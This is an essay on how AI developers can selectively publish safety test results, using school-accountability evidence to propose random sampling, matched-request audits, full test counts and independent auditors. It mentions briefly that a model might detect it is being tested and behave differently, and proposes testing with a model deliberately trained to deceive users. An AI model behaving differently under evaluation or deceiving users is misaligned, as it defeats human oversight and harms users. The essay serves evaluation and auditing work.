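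### What a completeness score can show

Reuel and colleagues instead score how much of the relevant information is available. Their Evaluation Cards are web pages that combine what is publicly known about a model, a benchmark and each published result. They use a list of 28 items, including what the benchmark is meant to measure and its known limitations. The median benchmark had information for 10.7 per cent of the items.

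A low score means that readers lack the information to interpret a result. The score doesn't measure whether the result is correct or the test is good. More importantly for selection, it covers only published benchmarks, so a developer that ran ten tests and published the four with the best results, each with excellent documentation, would score very well.

Two of the 28 items would help expose such a developer. One is a link to a *preregistration*, a plan that testers publish before they see any results. Readers could compare the reported tests with this plan to see whether any are missing. The other is a note on whether a benchmark is still in use or has been replaced, which would help explain blanks in a table of releases. Reuel and colleagues found neither item filled in for any of the 635 benchmarks.

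### Statistical tests for selective publication

Researchers who combine many studies of the same question, such as whether smaller classes help pupils, worry that studies with disappointing results go unpublished. They have developed tests to detect signs of missing studies in the published results.

One way to detect selection is to compare small tests with large ones, because small tests' results vary more by chance. Suppose a model fails 5 per cent of dangerous requests in the long run, and its developer publishes a result only if the measured failure rate is 5 per cent or lower. Published tests with 50 requests will then show an average failure rate of about 2.7 per cent, while those with 2,000 will show about 4.6 per cent. Without selection, both would average 5 per cent. A reader who plots the published rates against test size will therefore see lower failure rates in the smaller tests.

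Comparing large and small tests only works if they measure the same thing, and in AI they often don't. The small tests may be the difficult ones that need human markers. They would then show more failures because they are harder, which could hide signs of selection.

Another test is to count the results on each side of a cut-off, close to which Texas schools had the most to gain from exempting a few pupils. Without selection, about as many results should fall on one side as on the other within a narrow band around the cut-off. If 16 of 20 fall on the favourable side, the probability of a split at least that favourable by chance is only about 6 in 1,000. If there are only four results and all are favourable, the probability is 1 in 16, which is weak evidence of selection, and a single result just inside a limit proves nothing.

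Few safety reports contain anything like 20 comparable results. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvalCards* that developers under-report safety problems or present them selectively, and often publish scores without stating the measure used or how the testers worded their questions. They propose a short standard summary as a remedy. Their summary for OLMo 2, an open model, lists nine benchmarks of what the model can do but only one safety score, 80.6. That score combines six sets of test questions into a single number, which is too little data for a statistical test to find a pattern.

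A researcher who pooled reports from many companies would have more results and might well detect selective publication somewhere in the industry. But the researcher could not tell from the pooled results which companies were responsible, so a careful developer would fall under the same suspicion as the rest.

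## Detecting selection with outside access, and rules that require full counts

Published figures can give reason to suspect selection, but they seldom confirm or rule it out because they omit the cases needed to do so. Someone with access to a provider's records can compare the cases it reported with all the cases it had, and can choose at random which ones to examine. Education researchers have used random selection in this way for decades by studying schools that admit pupils by lottery.

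### What a lottery removes

A lottery study compares applicants who won a place at random with those who lost. Because only chance separates the two groups, they should be alike on average, even in ways that surveys don't measure, such as how much the parents care about education.

*Free to Choose* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Walters, 2018) applies the method to the Louisiana Scholarship Program, which pays private school fees for children from low-income families whose public schools have poor ratings. When too many children apply to a school, it must give priority to certain groups, such as siblings of current pupils, and then draw lots. The paper therefore compares only applicants with the same first-choice school, grade and priority. This left 1,412 children who applied in 2012, and the lottery winners and losers had similar family incomes and backgrounds.

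Some winners never used the voucher, and a few losers got into a voucher school anyway. Winning raised the chance of attending one by 68 percentage points. If winning affects scores only through attendance, then

effect of attending = (winners' average − losers' average) ÷ 0.68

In maths the winners scored 0.28 standard deviations below the losers a year later, so attending a voucher school lowered scores by about 0.41.

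| Subject | Winners minus losers | Effect of attending | Bounds allowing for missing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.49 to −0.18 |
| Reading and writing | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.21 to +0.10 |
| Science | −0.18 | −0.26 | −0.36 to −0.02 |
| Social studies | −0.23 | −0.33 | −0.40 to −0.03 |

These losses are very large. About 57 per cent of the children whose schooling depended on the draw would have passed maths without the voucher, and about 35 per cent passed with it. A weak intake can't explain the result, because those who lost the draw came from the same pool of applicants.

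The last column is needed because pupils can still go missing from the data after a lottery. Winners were 8 percentage points more likely than losers to have a test score, probably because voucher schools had to test them, while losers who left the public schools dropped out of the records. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues calculated bounds with a method similar to Lee's trimming. Within these bounds, the maths result is still a clear loss, but the reading result could be a small loss or a small gain.

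In New York, by contrast, a privately funded programme used a lottery to offer poor families vouchers worth $1,400 in 1997, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues convert its first-year effect on maths to a gain of 0.08 standard deviations. The original researchers had reported larger benefits for black pupils. In *Another Look at the New York City School Voucher Experiment* (2004), Krueger and Zhu put back pupils whom the first analysis had left out because they had no test score from before the lottery, and tried other ways of classifying pupils by race. The benefit for black pupils shrank and was no longer statistically reliable, so a result can depend on which pupils researchers count even when the lottery is fair.

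A lottery can show how a voucher affects only those children whose families applied. In Louisiana these were mostly poor black children whose families wanted to leave a low-rated public school. The result also covers only schools with more applicants than places.

A lottery does not remove selection among the schools themselves. The private schools that joined the Louisiana programme charged about 15 per cent less than those that stayed out, and had been losing pupils while the others grew. Losses in maths were larger at the cheaper schools. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suspect that the programme attracted weak schools, which is plausible, though they call this evidence only suggestive. The state barred schools from taking new voucher pupils if their existing ones scored badly, but the lottery results showed similar losses at barred schools and the rest. This suggests that the state's ratings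 were a poor guide to which schools lowered pupils' scores.

A company that buys AI systems could run its own lottery comparison by sending each incoming enquiry at random to one of two systems and comparing their errors. Neither developer could then gain from an easier mix of cases. The result would hold for that company's enquiries but might not apply to other companies'.

### Random samples drawn by an outsider

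For most safety claims, a random sample is more useful than a lottery, which makes two groups alike. An outsider could randomly sample test questions, models or logged interactions, and the sample would resemble the full set.

Suppose a developer has 200 test results and leaves ten bad ones out of its safety report. A reviewer gets the full list, picks 50 results at random and checks whether each is in the report. The chance of picking at least one of the missing ten is about 95 per cent, or 66 per cent with a sample of 20. The reviewer doesn't have to repeat any tests or guess which results the developer would rather hide.

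The developer must not draw the sample itself. If it did, and could quietly draw again, it would need only about 19 attempts on average to get 50 results with none of the bad ten among them. A computer can do that in an instant. A safer procedure has four steps:

1. The developer fixes its list of results and gives the reviewer a digital fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if anyone edited it.
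2. The reviewer chooses the entries by a random method.
3. The developer hands over the full record for each one.
4. The reviewer publishes how many were missing from the report, or differed from it.

This catches tests left out of the report but not tests missing from the list. A test that an engineer ran on a laptop and never recorded cannot be selected, just as a family that never applied cannot win a lottery. The best protection is software that records every test when it starts, before anyone knows the score.

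Sampling also makes it practical to assess a large number of models. China Economic Review described the safety disclosures of nine Chinese companies that had released 857 models, 31 of which had published results. Testing all 857 would be expensive, but an outsider who tested 60 at random could estimate the share that fail some minimum standard to within about 12 percentage points. That estimate would be crude, but much better than assuming that the 31 are typical.

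Random samples are close to useless for finding very rare events. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents. A random sample of 10,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of the four. A reviewer looking for such events has to search for warning signs, as Anthropic did, and can then sample the transcripts that the search rejected. But even if a random 3,000 of the roughly 470 million rejected transcripts were all harmless, the true rate of incidents among them could still be 1 in 1,000, which would be 470,000 incidents.

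### Sending matched requests

An audit study doesn't require the provider's permission. Bergman and McFarlin used emails to find out how schools treated different families, without seeing the schools' files. A researcher could study an AI system the same way by sending it matched requests.

To compare languages, the researcher would write several hundred requests in English and have fluent speakers translate them into, say, Zulu. The researcher would send each version to the same model from a new account, in random order, within the same few days. People who didn't know the purpose of the study would mark the answers. The requests should include harmless ones as well as dangerous ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything in Zulu would look very safe even though it was useless to Zulu speakers.

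Suppose the researcher sends 400 dangerous requests in both Zulu and English. The model gives a harmful answer to both versions of 8 requests, to only the Zulu version of 30, and to only the English version of 6. Its failure rate is 9.5 per cent in Zulu and 3.5 per cent in English. If language made no difference, the 36 requests that got a harmful answer in only one language should divide about evenly between the two, and the chance of 30 or more failing only in Zulu would be below 1 in 10,000.

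To compare types of user, the researcher could keep the request fixed and change a detail about the person, such as age, disability or whether their account is free. The same design could check whether outside testers see what customers see, by sending half of the matched requests from accounts the developer knows belong to testers and half from ordinary accounts. A clear difference between the two sets of responses would suggest that the testers had a different model or different safeguards, or that the model had detected the test.

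These studies are in some ways easier than the one on schools. The researcher doesn't have to invent a child or take up a secretary's time, and can repeat a request many times to average out chance. But a worse result in Zulu wouldn't prove that the developer had avoided Zulu speakers, because it might have tried hard but had too little Zulu text for training. Developers may also block accounts that send hundreds of dangerous requests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend legal safe harbours for researchers who test in good faith, which would help.

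### What outside reviewers get to see

Developers still do most of the testing described in their own safety reports. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal. There were few outside evaluators, and several companies used the same ones.

Those outsiders often have limited access, little information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Testers quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said they sometimes got days with a model instead of weeks, and often shared a single connection with other testers and soon used up its quota. A developer can therefore truthfully say that outsiders tested its model even if they had time for only the quickest tests.

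METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, went much further. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to a lot of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company has just released a model, so the review now includes models that only staff use.

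The weak point is that any company could have left without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its private information. Suppose six companies join such a review, three turn out to have poor safeguards, and two of those three leave. The published report then covers four companies, one of which has poor safeguards, so the share has dropped from a half to a quarter even though every sentence in the report is true and the reviewers have done nothing wrong. The published average improves as it does with push-out, except that here the hard cases remove themselves.

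Nothing suggests that a company did leave. But readers don't know how many companies began, so they can't calculate bounds or even tell whether they need to. The option to leave can also influence a report even if no company uses it. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected the design, and that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

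METR was open about all this and described the exercise as a pilot. Without the exit option, some of the four companies might have refused to take part, and an incomplete review is better than none. A simple improvement would be to publish the names of the companies invited and of those that accepted before the reviewers reach any conclusions. Companies could still leave, but readers would know which ones had.

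In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the team at six people and quotes the conditions. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms clearly improve on those of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely. They don't guarantee that readers will see the evidence, as the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment showed.

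Access is of limited use if nobody acts on the findings. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It judged 179 of them to be significant risks involving an identifiable model or developer. For 154 of those (86 per cent), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, or without crediting the evaluator. The share they ignored may therefore be lower than 86 per cent, but readers can't tell whether a problem was fixed if the company didn't announce it.

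### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A developer that can't select its test results may still be able to select its reviewer. If five organisations could do the review and one is known to be lenient, choosing that one has much the same effect as choosing an easy test.

The dispute over independence has centred on METR because Anthropic's chief executive presented embedded evaluators as a way to verify the company's commitments and compared them to bank supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. *Why AI evaluation regimes are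 bad*, written from within the campaign group ControlAI, argues more broadly that evaluation organisations claim an independence from AI companies that they don't have.

According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR does not take payment for its assessments, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free use of their models. It has also published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. Social ties don't prove bias, and people who have never worked near an AI company may not know where to look. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement that Anthropic chose to make.

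One of Anthropic's criteria, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and the two expect to invest at least $1 billion each in this kind of work over five years. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in those businesses trusting AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

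*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving to or from a company they audit. It also proposes standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor still depends heavily on what the company provides, so the audit can find mistakes in that material but is poorly suited to finding what the company kept back. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception, and nobody yet knows how to reach levels 3 and 4.

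Some of the best evidence that the choice of auditor matters comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors then reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because these changes were made together, random assignment may explain only part of the improvement. AI has few qualified auditors, which makes random assignment harder, but a central fund would work with any number of them.

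Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, suggest that each evaluation should come with a short, standard card stating who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. They scored 20 existing reports from developers and outside evaluators on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on selection and payment. They gave the least detail on the facts a reader would need to judge whether the developer had picked a convenient reviewer.

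### Making omission costly in schools

Outside reviewers find selection after it has happened, but rules can reduce what providers gain from selecting. School systems have tried several such rules.

American federal law has required schools to test at least 95 per cent of their pupils since the No Child Left Behind Act, with the same minimum for groups such as disabled pupils. Its successor, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, added a penalty to the arithmetic:

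official pass rate = passes ÷ (95 per cent of pupils, or the number tested if that is larger)

The Texas-style school discussed earlier, where 78 of 100 pupils would pass, has a pass rate of 78 per cent if it tests everyone. If it keeps away 15 pupils who would fail, the ordinary calculation gives 78/85 = 92 per cent. The official calculation counts missing pupils beyond the first five as failures, so it gives 78/95 = 82 per cent. Excluding the other ten pupils gains the school nothing, but excluding the first five would be enough to lift it over a cut-off of 80.

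The effect of the 95 per cent rule is hard to tell, because it applied to the whole country at once and left no states for comparison. It didn't guarantee attendance. In 2015 about a fifth of eligible pupils in New York State refused the state tests, mostly as part of a protest by parents, and the federal government did not withhold money. But the refusals were visible because officials had to count everybody.

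The evidence for random admission is clearer. In Louisiana, as in Milwaukee's early programme, accepted and rejected applicants were alike, as one would expect if schools obeyed the draw. California also requires charter schools with too many applicants to hold a lottery, but the lottery doesn't fill every place. *Striving and thriving*, a study of applicants to five Los Angeles charter schools, had to exclude children admitted outside the lottery because a sibling already attended. A fair draw also can't control who takes up a place. Louisiana's voucher users came from families with an average income of about $17,400, compared with $15,500 for all applicants.

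From 2008, Chile paid participating schools about 50 per cent more for each poor pupil. In return, the schools had to stop charging those pupils fees, accept limits on selection and meet targets for results. Murnane, Waldman and colleagues, in *The Consequences of Educational Voucher Reform in Chile* (2017), found that fourth-grade scores rose markedly over the next five years and that the gap between richer and poorer pupils shrank by about a third. They credited extra support and accountability in schools that already served many poor children. Poor pupils moving to private schools played only a small part, so the larger voucher doesn't seem to have done much to make private schools compete for them.

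In *Illusory Gains from Chile's Targeted School Voucher Experiment* (2019), Feigenberg, Yan and Rivkin dispute even the gains and doubt that the programme caused them. The scores also come from the same national test that some weak pupils did not take. Chile is therefore reasonable evidence that paying more for hard cases does no obvious harm, but weak evidence that it ends selection.

A law passed in 2015 went further by banning most selection by publicly funded schools, phasing out their fees and moving admissions to a central system, which matches families' preferences to places and breaks ties by lot. The system started in one region in 2016 and spread gradually, so researchers could compare places that had it with places still waiting. Kutscher, Nath and Urzúa, in *Centralized Admission Systems and School Segregation* (2023), found that the effect depended on the area. Segregation rose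 where private schools were already common, largely because better-off families moved to private schools, which the law did not cover.

### Full counts for AI tests

An equivalent of the 95 per cent rule would require a developer to state how many cases it should have tested and would count unexplained gaps against it. The developer with 200 eligible cases that reports on 150 and finds 3 failures has a stated success rate of 98 per cent. If missing cases beyond the first 10 (5 per cent of 200) counted as failures, the rate would be 147/190, or 77 per cent. The lower rate is a penalty rather than an estimate of how safe the model is, and the developer can remove the penalty by finishing the tests or explaining why it didn't.

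For this to work, the developer has to publish its list of planned tests before it knows the results. A similar practice in medicine may have helped. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large trials funded by an American government institute, which began to register their main outcomes in advance around 2000. The share reporting a significant benefit fell from 57 per cent before then to 8 per cent afterwards. Other things also changed over those years, but we would expect such a drop if researchers had previously been free to emphasise whichever outcome came out well.

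A developer could summarise the result in a few lines, stating for example that it planned 40 tests, ran 37 and reports 35. It would add that it had no qualified markers for the three it didn't run, and that it withheld two for security reasons, including one that the model failed. An outsider needs to check these reasons occasionally, since Chile's disability exemptions fell once officials began to inspect the certificates.

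The same statement could cover models. It would give the number the company released or used internally during the year, how many it tested, and how many of the untested ones were minor variants of a tested model. Counts by number of users would keep a dozen rarely used variants from making a careful company look negligent. Competitors would learn little from the number of internal models alone.

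If a missing test counts as a failure, a cautious developer will plan only tests that it expects to finish and pass. Someone else therefore has to choose some of the tests, as governments choose which exam pupils sit. Chile's experience also suggests that developers will shift their activity to whatever the rule leaves out, such as models just under a size threshold.

### What the law requires so far

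None of the three main sets of rules for advanced AI asks for a full public count, though each has parts of one.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before putting it on the market. The report must include results from the relevant evaluations and, for each evaluation, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs. This is the closest thing in law to the random sampling described above, but the company draws the examples itself. The Code also expects companies to use outside evaluators in many cases, and to explain why if they used none. It asks companies to give these evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define the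 word. The public may get only a summary of the report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If they redact something, they must describe the kind of material and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also send a state office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which addresses part of the problem of internal models. But the law doesn't require a list of planned tests, so a developer can leave out a test that its framework never mentioned without explaining why.

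New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The governor and legislature agreed to amend it to follow California's law closely, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The act has the same gaps as California's law on planned tests and untested models.

The effect of these laws depends largely on how officials apply them. Where a law sets only a vague duty to summarise, a regulator that can ask for more detail could require something close to a full count, or accept a page of reassurance. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

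### Cost, leaks and well-filled forms

Full testing is expensive, and some testers told Axios that the computing needed to measure advanced security skills was becoming prohibitive. A rule that every model must take every test would favour the richest companies and might delay useful fixes. Testing a random sample of models would avoid much of this problem, because a developer that knows any model might be chosen has a reason to take care with all of them. Requiring a full count adds almost no expense, because the developer only has to state what it did.

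Developers also worry that outsiders will leak dangerous test questions or commercial secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. Someone stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and attackers later probed its network and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses. Each additional reviewer increases the risk of a leak. Inspection on the developer's premises reduces that risk, and a list of topics tested, with pass counts, can be published without revealing any questions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which would allow a company to refuse on security grounds, though it could still be required to disclose the refusal.

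A complete form can still describe a bad test, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly evaluators reported their work, so an evaluation with no outside review could get full marks by saying so and giving a reason. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. A developer could plan 40 weak tests, run them all, publish every result and have perfect coverage.

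A trial on a model with a known fault can reveal that, though counting can't. A reviewer could put a model that researchers have trained to deceive its users or help with dangerous requests through the developer's tests, without telling the testers which model it is. If the faulty model passes all 40, the same result for the developer's own model is very little evidence that it lacks that fault.
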